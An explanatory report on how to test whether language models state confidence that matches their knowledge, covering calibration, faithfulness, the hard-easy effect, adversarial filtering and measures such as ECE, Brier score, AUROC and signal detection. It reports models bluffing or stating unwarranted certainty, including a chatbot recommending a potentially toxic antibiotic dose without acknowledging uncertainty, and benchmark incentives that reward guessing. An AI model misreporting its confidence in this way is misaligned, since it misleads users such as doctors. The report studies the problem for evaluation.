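# Separating domain knowledge from general disposition when testing models' honesty about uncertainty

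## What is honesty about uncertainty, and what could make it differ between domains?

A language model is honest about uncertainty when it sounds as sure as it has reason to be. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes this honesty as a disposition to assert what the model has good grounds for, qualify what is doubtful and hold back what it does not know. It is different from accuracy, because a model may flag its weak answers or bluff about them however often it is right. Evaluators test for honesty by asking questions whose answers they know and comparing how sure the model sounds with how often it is right. The questions in any such test come from particular subjects, and a result in one subject may not hold in another.

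*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six investigators each gave three patient descriptions to six freely available chatbots between July and September 2025, producing 18 answers per chatbot. Microsoft Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg a day of the antibiotic cefepime, a potentially toxic dose, for a patient whose kidneys had stopped producing urine. Copilot acknowledged uncertainty about its ability to answer in only one of its 18 answers, so it recommended this dose at least once without such a warning.

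An evaluator who sees this will want to know how the same chatbot would answer a lawyer's question about a statute. Perhaps it gives firm answers on any subject, in which case the lawyer should expect it to state invented law just as firmly. Or perhaps it lacks the knowledge about kidney failure needed to detect the mistake, and would do better on law. The first possibility concerns the model's *disposition*, its tendency to commit to an answer or hedge at a given level of knowledge, whatever the subject. Medicine and law are *domains*, subject areas from which an evaluator draws a set of questions. A domain can also be much narrower, such as a single programming language.

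The dosing study covers one domain and cannot settle the matter, but it does show why the matter is hard. Claude, Copilot and Perplexity all agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 69.3% of the time. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in 18 of 18 answers, Perplexity in six and Copilot in one. That looks like a pure difference in disposition, with knowledge held equal. Yet when the investigators checked the same answers against a standard hospital drug reference, Claude's agreement fell to 27.7%, while Copilot's stayed at 69.3%. Whether two models "know the same amount" depends on the yardstick. (Three cases are also very few, and the chatbots are versions from mid-2025.)

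### How a model shows uncertainty

A model can report to the user how likely its answer is to be right. This *stated confidence* can be a number ("90% sure") or a phrase on a scale ("almost certain"). The model can also *hedge*, using wording that weakens a claim without withholding it, as in "the dose is probably one gram". Or it can *abstain* by declining to answer, typically with "I don't know".

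People usually express uncertainty by hedging, which is vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people used and understood the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Numbers are exact but awkward in conversation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. Abstaining is clear, but it withholds an answer that might have been right.

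The way a model is asked to express uncertainty can change how honest it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short logic stories that leave a question open. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model must say whether it is in the blue box. The right response is "it might be", "I don't know", or anything below 5 on a certainty scale from 1 to 5. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in ordinary words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. Each story contained all the relevant knowledge. This is only one small model, and it had to give the number without answering the question first, which may have increased its overconfidence. Still, an evaluator who used numeric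 scores for medicine and ordinary words for law could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference between domains.

### Faithfulness and calibration

A model's expressed confidence could match the world or the model's own internal state. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Matching the internal state is usually called *faithfulness*. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats a model as internally uncertain of an answer if it would probably give a conflicting one when asked again. A faithful model sounds hesitant about those answers and firm about the stable ones.

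Faithfulness and calibration can each occur without the other. Suppose a model answers 100 dosing questions and gives almost word-for-word the same answer each time a question is repeated. It states 95% confidence throughout but gets only 60 right. The model is faithful because it reports its internal state accurately, but it is badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call errors of this kind "honest mistakes".

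Suppose a second model also gets 60 right and states 60% confidence on every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but half of its answers are stable, with an internal confidence of 90%, and half are shaky, at 30%. The model therefore misreports its confidence in every answer, and a doctor reading them can't tell which half to check. The stated confidence has no *discrimination*, meaning that it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and hedging every answer equally has the same defect.

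Faithfulness therefore has to be scored claim by claim. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains one firm claim and one hedged claim. The score is the average gap between how firmly the model states each claim and its internal confidence in that claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how models monitor their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that even leading models largely fail this kind of test.

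The dosing study roughly illustrates the failure. When one investigator gave ChatGPT the same case in three fresh sessions, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 469% relative to the lowest. By the standard of Yona and colleagues, ChatGPT was very uncertain, but none of its 18 answers acknowledged this. Claude's repeated answers matched each other even less often, and all 18 carried a warning. Those warnings could be called faithful or merely habitual, because a warning on every answer would look the same whether or not the model had any access to its own uncertainty.

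A model might report its internal state faithfully in every domain and still be miscalibrated in medicine alone, because its internal state is misleading there. Retraining how it expresses uncertainty would not help with that.

### A general disposition, thin knowledge, or both

The case for a general disposition starts from incentives. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstention earns zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score, so developers who train and select for scores will end up with something like Model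 B. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, ranging from competition mathematics to software repair, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This incentive is the same for pharmacology and contract law, so if it shapes models, it should make them guess too often in both.

This argument is about what training rewards, and Kalai and colleagues did not compare domains, but some experiments suggest the same thing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers framed as their own with that in answers framed as the user's. The "own" framing raised confidence by up to 19.5% on school mathematics and up to 10.9% on questions about common misconceptions. Framing adds nothing to what a model knows, so the extra confidence comes from something other than knowledge, and it appears on quite different tasks.

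Şenol and colleagues come closer to isolating disposition. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should not be able to answer from knowledge, about invented entities, events after the end of training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The models' composite honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nearly all of them could extract information from a document when it was there. So models differ widely in how they respond when they don't know the answer. However, models that abstained or hedged more were not reliably better calibrated on the questions they did answer. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 14 models, but "disposition" may be more than one trait.

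The rival explanation is that honesty about uncertainty depends on the domain. A model's confidence follows what it knows, and problems are concentrated where it knows little. Kalai and colleagues also provide the first half of this argument. They prove that for arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict, a model fresh from its initial training on text should err at least about as often as the share of facts that occurred only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Domains surely differ in how many of their facts are this rare, and cefepime doses for a child on continuous dialysis must be near the extreme.

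Rarity explains a model's errors. To explain its confidence in them, we also have to assume that the knowledge it lacks is the same knowledge it would need to spot them. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports results consistent with this: models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog, and better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. But the models also score worst in the rare languages, and hard questions tend to inflate overconfidence whatever its cause.

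The two explanations can both be partly true, and some evidence suggests how they might combine. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, propose that a model decides whether to answer in two stages, first forming an internal confidence signal and then comparing it with a threshold. They measured GPT-4o's internal confidence on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

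They then intervened in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Adding a pattern of internal activity typical of high confidence lowered abstention to 7.0%, and adding the opposite pattern raised it to 66.5%. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in the confidence signal and about a quarter through changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision, which suggests that the signal and the rule are at least partly separate.

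One mixed explanation is that the threshold is general but the quality of the confidence signal varies by domain. Suppose a model answers whenever its internal confidence exceeds 77%, in law and medicine alike. In law, 85% of the answers that clear this threshold are right. In medicine, the signal is too high on unfamiliar drugs, and only 55% of the answers that clear it are right. The model would look careful in law and reckless in medicine, although it applied the same rule to both. Whether real models work this way is an open question. The 77% figure comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who used a single set of factual questions and a prompt that urged caution, so it may not carry over to other subjects or instructions. Liu and colleagues found early evidence that the quality of models' confidence does vary by domain, but found no study of whether one mechanism or several produce it.

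### What turns on the answer

The cause of a model's overconfidence affects how well a test in one domain predicts its behaviour in another. If overconfidence is a general disposition, results in medicine are good evidence about law, and an evaluator can run fewer tests. If it depends on what the model knows, each domain needs its own test, and a good result in a well-covered subject gives false reassurance about an obscure one. If both disposition and knowledge matter, a medical test would show how much confidence the model requires before it answers, but not how often those answers are right in law.

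The remedy for wrong answers depends on their cause. Honest mistakes call for more knowledge, through training data or access to reference works, while a general tendency to guess calls for different incentives. Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks state a confidence threshold and penalise errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

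Developers can also train how a model expresses confidence by itself. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained two models to state confidence much closer to their accuracy, and the accuracy itself barely changed. The models' stated confidence also improved, though less, in medicine and law, which were not part of the training. So knowledge and the expression of confidence can change separately, at least under this kind of training.

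If a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, making the model more cautious also suppresses many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as current methods do. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A developer who mistook a lack of knowledge for a problem of disposition would lose correct answers this way without filling the gap in knowledge.

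*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) points out that developers often cannot tell which problem they have. One way to find out is to compare *model variants*, which are models that share an origin and differ in a known way, such as a base model and a version with extra medical training. If the medical version also becomes more confident about contract law, where it has learned nothing new, medical knowledge cannot fully explain the increase in confidence.

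## Why do harder questions make the same model look more overconfident?

A model with the same disposition in every domain can still look more overconfident in domains where its accuracy is lower. Suppose its mean stated confidence is always 0.5 + 0.4 × accuracy, where accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. In contract law it gets 90% right and states 86% confidence on average, which makes it 4 points underconfident. In kidney medicine it gets 40% right and states 66%, which makes it 26 points overconfident, even though the same rule produced both results.

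The *overconfidence score* is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a negative score means underconfidence. For this invented model, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 × accuracy. It is zero when the model gets about 83% of questions right, and it rises on harder questions because the model's confidence falls by only 4 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy.

### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists found this pattern in people long before anyone tested language models. They call it the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are most overconfident on hard sets of questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1977, a year after *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) described them. Participants chose between two answers, then gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they had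 chosen correctly. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. In one of the hardest tasks, participants looked at a stock's chart and predicted whether its price would be up or down three weeks later. They were right 47% of the time, and their confidence had no visible relation to which answers were correct.

Another of these experiments tested whether people judge the limits of their knowledge better in their own field, even when they know no more of the answers. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was the same on both. The test was small, but the domain made no visible difference when difficulty was equal.

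In the early experiments, researchers often sorted questions into hard and easy by how many participants got them right. This exaggerates the hard-easy effect, for reasons explained below. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) avoided the problem in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* by fixing difficulty in advance. It is easier to say which of two cities has more people when one is far larger, so they used the ratio of the two numbers to measure difficulty. Their 35 participants answered 500 questions of this kind, and the effect still appeared.

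They summarised each person's result as a sensitivity ratio, the change in mean confidence between hard and easy questions divided by the change in accuracy. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0 means confidence does not respond to difficulty. The invented model above has a ratio of 0.4. Untrained participants averaged 0.37, people with earlier practice in calibration averaged 0.30, and eight researchers and assistants who knew the overconfidence literature averaged 0.60.

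The people with practice had the best calibration on the test as a whole, even though their sensitivity was the lowest. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this was luck, because the group's confidence would have matched its accuracy on a test where it got about 63% right, and it got 67% right on this one. The experts' confidence would have matched their accuracy on a test where they got 58% right, but they got 75% right and were underconfident. A harder test could have reversed the ranking. Similarly, one of two model variants can look better calibrated on the same medical test because the test happens to be near the difficulty at which that variant's confidence matches its accuracy.

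### Noise and regression to the mean

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained such patterns by random error in people's judgments. This error makes confidence and accuracy only loosely correlated, so cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other (*regression to the mean*). When accuracy on a set of questions is unusually low, confidence will usually be low too, but not by as much. People therefore appear overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, even if they have no bias towards either.

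A model can look overconfident on harder questions even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose half of its questions come from law, where it gets 90% right, and half from medicine, where it gets 50% right. It classifies three quarters of the law questions as easy and three quarters of the medicine questions as hard. It gets 80% of the "easy" questions right (three quarters of 90% plus one quarter of 50%) and 60% of the "hard" ones, and its confidence matches those figures exactly. But its mean confidence is 75% in law, 15 points too low, and 65% in medicine, 15 points too high.

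Making this model more cautious everywhere would improve its calibration in medicine but worsen it in law. The model doesn't clearly distinguish the questions that are hard for it from the easier ones. It could also become less overconfident in medicine by learning that it is weak in that subject.

Real models seem to have a noisy sense of difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation, without solving it. They rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks were barely related to their own success.

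### Why the score falls with accuracy almost by construction

A natural way to look for the hard-easy effect is to plot the overconfidence score against accuracy for many sets of questions and see whether the line slopes down. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that it nearly always will. If *d* is accuracy on a set of questions and *f* is mean confidence, the overconfidence score is *f* − *d*, and its covariance with accuracy is

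cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*).

The negative term on the right is there because accuracy appears on both axes, the second time with a minus sign. The line slopes down unless cov(*d*, *f*) is at least as large as var(*d*), that is, unless mean confidence rises by at least one point for every point of accuracy.

Someone who states confidence at random fails this condition, because the covariance of confidence with accuracy is zero. A judge who knows the exact chance of being right on every question also fails it. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example in which a judge has a true accuracy of 75% on each of four equally hard sets of questions, and states 75% confidence on all of them. By luck, the measured accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The judge looks underconfident on the "easy" sets and overconfident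 on the "hard" ones, and the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is exactly −1. The same kind of luck affects which questions count as hard when they are sorted by how many people got them right.

Merkle concludes that the hard-easy effect cannot separate good judges from bad ones, since both show it. He is right about the direction of the slope, but its size can still be informative. In his calculations the sets are random draws from one pool of questions, so they differ in difficulty only by chance. Chance matters less in large sets. With a true accuracy of 75%, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6 points on 50 questions, but only 1.4 points on 1,000. If law and medicine really differ in difficulty and each has 1,000 questions, a model whose confidence on every question equaled its exact chance of being right would show almost no hard-easy effect. A steep slope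 there would mean that the tested model's confidence changes too little with difficulty.

For people, Juslin and colleagues found that much of the slope disappears after correction. In 17 sets of data from their own laboratory, the overconfidence score fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy. They removed the luck shared by the two measures by calculating accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. They also allowed for the ends of the scale, where errors can go only one way. For example, a person who is certain can misreport this only by stating less than 100%. After both corrections, the slope was −0.20, not reliably different from zero. They warn that errors may build up when corrections are combined.

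### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, after committing in advance to their main analyses. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the researchers classed the other six as chat models. Every model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Overall they were 88% confident and 79% correct, an overconfidence score of 9 points. (Weighting each set by its number of questions, the detailed results come to about 81% and 72%, which gives the same gap.)

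The average hides large differences between the sets. These figures are means over the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, multiple choice) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
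| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But the largest overconfidence score was on the logic puzzles, not on the sets with the lowest accuracy. The sets differ in more than difficulty. In HaluEval, the models only judged answers that the researchers supplied, so its "accuracy" is the share of those answers that were true, which doesn't depend on what a model knows.

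A set of questions can also be hard for one model and easy for another. Four of the 11 models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was 86% confident on these puzzles and got 36% right, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 82% confident and got 97% right. Their overconfidence scores therefore differ by about 65 points, although their stated confidence differs by only 4. The science questions are better evidence about disposition because both models got at least 97% of them right. Their scores there differ by about 10 points, since GPT-4o was 92% confident and o3 was 83%.

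The logic puzzles also deserve some caution because Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a usable answer, which left 86 of the original 230 puzzles. Across all the sets, they dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". Those responses were few, but they showed a model's uncertainty most plainly.

### Changing difficulty and nothing else

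Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to separate difficulty from everything else that varies between question sets. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model must guess the person's age at death and state how likely that guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing its subject or wording.

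The true probability comes from US government life tables. For each age inside the margin, the researchers multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the results. If a model guesses 78 for a man who has reached 25, with a margin of 5 years, the sum runs over every age from 73 to 83. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability any guess could achieve. This design avoids the problem Merkle identified, because difficulty doesn't depend on the model's score, and lucky or unlucky runs of answers don't affect the true probabilities.

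The hard-easy effect still appeared. With a margin of 1 year, models were 34.2% confident on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence rose by 46, a sensitivity ratio of about 0.56.

This average covers very different models. Michael and colleagues calculated the slope of each model's overconfidence score against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence adjusts fully and 1 if it does not adjust at all. Chat models averaged 0.732 and reasoning models 0.168. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about 80% however narrow the margin. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.053. The groups overlap a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of the reasoning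 model Claude Sonnet 4.

The quality of the guesses explains very little of this. The reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being within the margin and the chat models' guesses 52.8%, against a maximum of 56.8%. The groups were almost equally accurate on the same questions, but they differed greatly in how far their confidence followed difficulty. An evaluator therefore can't correct every model's score for difficulty by the same amount, because the right correction for DeepSeek-R1 would be far too small for Claude Haiku 3.

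The difference might still come from another kind of knowledge, because the life tables are public and a model that has memorised them can calculate the probability instead of judging it. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. When the researchers kept only responses with no such evidence, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.728 for chat models and 0.197 for reasoning models. However, this left at most 45 responses from each of the three models with the most evidence of memorisation, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test, because 692 of its responses remained, and its slope stayed at about 0.18. Memorised tables are therefore unlikely to explain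 the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

How closely a model's confidence tracks difficulty also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models showed the hard-easy effect, and their confidence responded less to difficulty than the confidence of human participants in Moore and Healy (2008), *The trouble with overconfidence*. The researchers then asked each model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them. GPT-4o's confidence became more sensitive to difficulty, while Claude 3 Sonnet's and Llama 3's still changed fairly little.

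The new method mostly lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's confidence across subjects. On expert physics, the model's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence) fell from 55.6 to 16.7 points. On high school biology, where the model got almost 90% of answers right, the error rose from 2.3 to 11.3 points. If Xu and colleagues had tested only expert physics, the method would have appeared to improve calibration.

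### Questions selected because people or models fail them

Test writers can also produce overconfidence through their choice of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who relies on the well-known link between potatoes and Ireland will be confident and wrong, even if such associations are usually a good guide. Test writers like these questions because the answers are surprising.

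Juslin and colleagues measured how much this matters for people by comparing 95 results from tests whose writers picked the questions with 35 from tests that drew questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on picked questions and 1 point on random ones. Critics had attributed such differences to the hard-easy effect, arguing that picked questions are harder. But when Juslin and colleagues matched hard tests from both groups at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still 10 points on picked questions and 5 on random ones.

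AI benchmark developers often use *adversarial filtering*, which means keeping only questions that existing models get wrong. This can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, stating 90% confidence on half of them and 50% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. It makes 50 mistakes in the first half and 250 in the second. On a benchmark built from those 300 mistakes, the model's average stated confidence is 57%, but its accuracy is zero because the filter removed every question it answered correctly.

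*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used a filter of this kind. The organisers first gave contributors' questions to several leading models. A question with a short written answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The organisers asked models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. In the first published results, the models answered less than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 70%.

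A user who asked these questions would have received confident wrong answers, but those errors are weak evidence of how the same models behave on ordinary questions. At 5% accuracy, the invented model from the start of this section would state 52% confidence and be 47 points overconfident, although it is slightly underconfident in law. The first models did worse than that, so they may well have been less sensitive to difficulty, but the filter makes it hard to tell by how much.

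Filtering is a particular problem for comparisons between domains or model variants. If the medical questions in a benchmark went through a filter and the legal ones did not, models will look more overconfident in medicine. If the filter used the base model but not its medical fine-tune, it selected for the base model's mistakes, and the fine-tune will look better partly for that reason. The overconfidence score can also shift without any change in the model if the benchmark's questions change, as they did in the factual test AA-Omniscience, or if an automatic grader is harsher in one subject.

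### Answer formats and guessing

The number of answer options affects how overconfident a model looks because it sets how often the model can be right by guessing. A model that has no knowledge of a subject should give 50% confidence on true/false questions, 20% on questions with five options, and close to 0% when it has to write the answer itself. If it gives 50% in all three cases, it is perfectly calibrated on the first, 30 points overconfident on the second, and almost 50 points overconfident on the third, even though its knowledge and stated confidence are the same in each.

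*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes accuracy more comparable across formats by correcting it for chance. With *K* options, the corrected accuracy is

(accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*),

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A raw accuracy of 60% becomes 20% on true/false questions but 50% on questions with five options. Two domains with the same raw accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in how much the model knows. The correction helps an evaluator match domains by difficulty, but the corrected figure can't simply replace accuracy in the overconfidence score. A model that states 60% and gets 60% of true/false questions right is well calibrated, and subtracting the corrected 20% would make it look 40 points overconfident.

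## Which measures stay comparable when models know different amounts?

A medical fine-tune usually gets more medical questions right than its base model. Comparing their honesty about uncertainty therefore requires a measure that does not change merely because accuracy does. None of the common measures fully meets this standard, but some come much closer than others.

### Calibration measures

The overconfidence score rises with difficulty, and it can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 80% of them right, and states 60% confidence on the other half and gets 70% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the score is zero.

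*Expected calibration error* (ECE) stops the errors from cancelling. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the size of the gap in each:

ECE = Σ *w* × |*a* − *f*|

Here *w* is the share of all answers that fall in a bin, *a* is the accuracy in that bin and *f* is the mean confidence there. Both gaps in the example are 10 points, so the ECE is 10 points. When all the gaps have the same sign, ECE equals the size of the overconfidence score, so it changes just as much with accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero in a domain where it gets 90% right, and 30 points in a domain where it gets 60% right.

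A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A states 90% confidence on every answer and gets 90% right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Model B gets 80% right, stating 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. Its ECE is 16 points, yet a user could catch every error by checking the answers marked 60%.

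The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.090 and Model B 0.074, so the more useful model comes first. If all the answers in a bin share one confidence value, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ *w*(*f* − *a*)² − Σ *w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*)

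*A* is accuracy over all the questions. The first part, *reliability*, is a squared calibration error. The second, *resolution*, lowers the total and grows as accuracy differs more between bins. The third, *uncertainty*, depends on accuracy alone. The three parts are 0, 0 and 0.09 for Model A, and 0.074, 0.16 and 0.16 for Model B.

Because of the third part, the total is a poor basis for comparing models that know different amounts. If two models each state their own overall accuracy on every question, both are perfectly calibrated and equally uninformative, but the one with 50% accuracy scores 0.25 and the one with 90% scores 0.09. Reporting the parts separately only partly solves this. Reliability still depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution can never exceed *A*(1 − *A*), so the more accurate of these two models has a lower maximum.

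### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUROC = *C* / *P*

*P* is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and *C* is the number of those pairs where the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. If a model states 90%, 90% and 70% on three right answers and 80% and 60% on two wrong ones, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Model A gets 0.5, the same as chance, and Model B gets a perfect 1.

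AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model could state 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. That model would have perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

The formula for AUROC does not include accuracy, but the result still depends on the mix of difficulty in a test. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 95 right, then states 60% on 100 hard ones and gets 40 right. Its AUROC over all 200 is 0.81. Within either half it is 0.5, because the model's stated confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty. The same model will therefore look more discerning in a domain where difficulty varies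 widely than in one where every question is hard.

An evaluator can check for this by adjusting for difficulty. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for a model judging cases with clear, moderate or ambiguous evidence. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, missing or conflicting information and the format of the prompt, confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so the model's confidence reflected more than how clear each case was.

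AUROC is easiest to interpret when accuracy stays the same. Steyvers and colleagues could interpret a rise in AUROC after training as better discrimination because accuracy had barely changed. When a medical fine-tune has learned more medicine, its accuracy changes too, so a rise in AUROC is harder to interpret.

### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a signal distinguishes between cases from how someone acts on it. Like the account of Kumaran and colleagues, it describes confidence using an internal signal and a threshold, here called the *criterion*. The signal tends to be stronger for right answers, but its values for right and wrong answers overlap. The model states an answer firmly when the signal exceeds the criterion and hedges otherwise.

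Two proportions locate that line. The hit rate *H* is the share of right answers that the model states firmly, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong answers that it states firmly. If both groups of signals follow normal curves of equal width, then

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and the criterion is the line's position relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means the model commits readily.

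Suppose one model firmly states 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while another firmly states 50% and 16%. Both have a sensitivity of 1, so they distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well. But their criteria are −0.5 and +0.5, so the first model answers firmly on weaker evidence. This difference is close to what this report means by a disposition.

Unlike the overconfidence score, neither quantity depends directly on the share of right answers. Suppose the bolder model has the same sensitivity and criterion in two domains, and states 90% confidence when it is firm and 50% when it hedges. In the domain where it answers 90% of questions correctly, its mean confidence is 82%, so it looks 8 points underconfident. In the domain where it answers 40% correctly, its mean confidence is 75%, so it looks 35 points overconfident.

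The criterion is also the part that should respond to incentives. In people, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers moves the criterion, while making the stimulus harder to perceive lowers sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean ran a similar test on language models that had to choose between two answers, so the criterion measured a model's leaning toward one answer over the other. When GPT-5 judged whether sentences came from speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13. It moved to −1.21 when the prompt described one answer as high-risk, and to 1.00 when the prompt described the other answer that way. In both cases the model became more reluctant to give the risky answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium mostly shifted in the right direction too, but by less. The separation between criterion and sensitivity was not perfect, since on another task GPT-5's sensitivity changed by up to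 41% between prompts.

Training may also affect mainly the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that a small Llama 3 model had similar sensitivity with and without instruction tuning, but different criteria. However, the study measured confidence by the probability of the generated text, not by what the model told the user.

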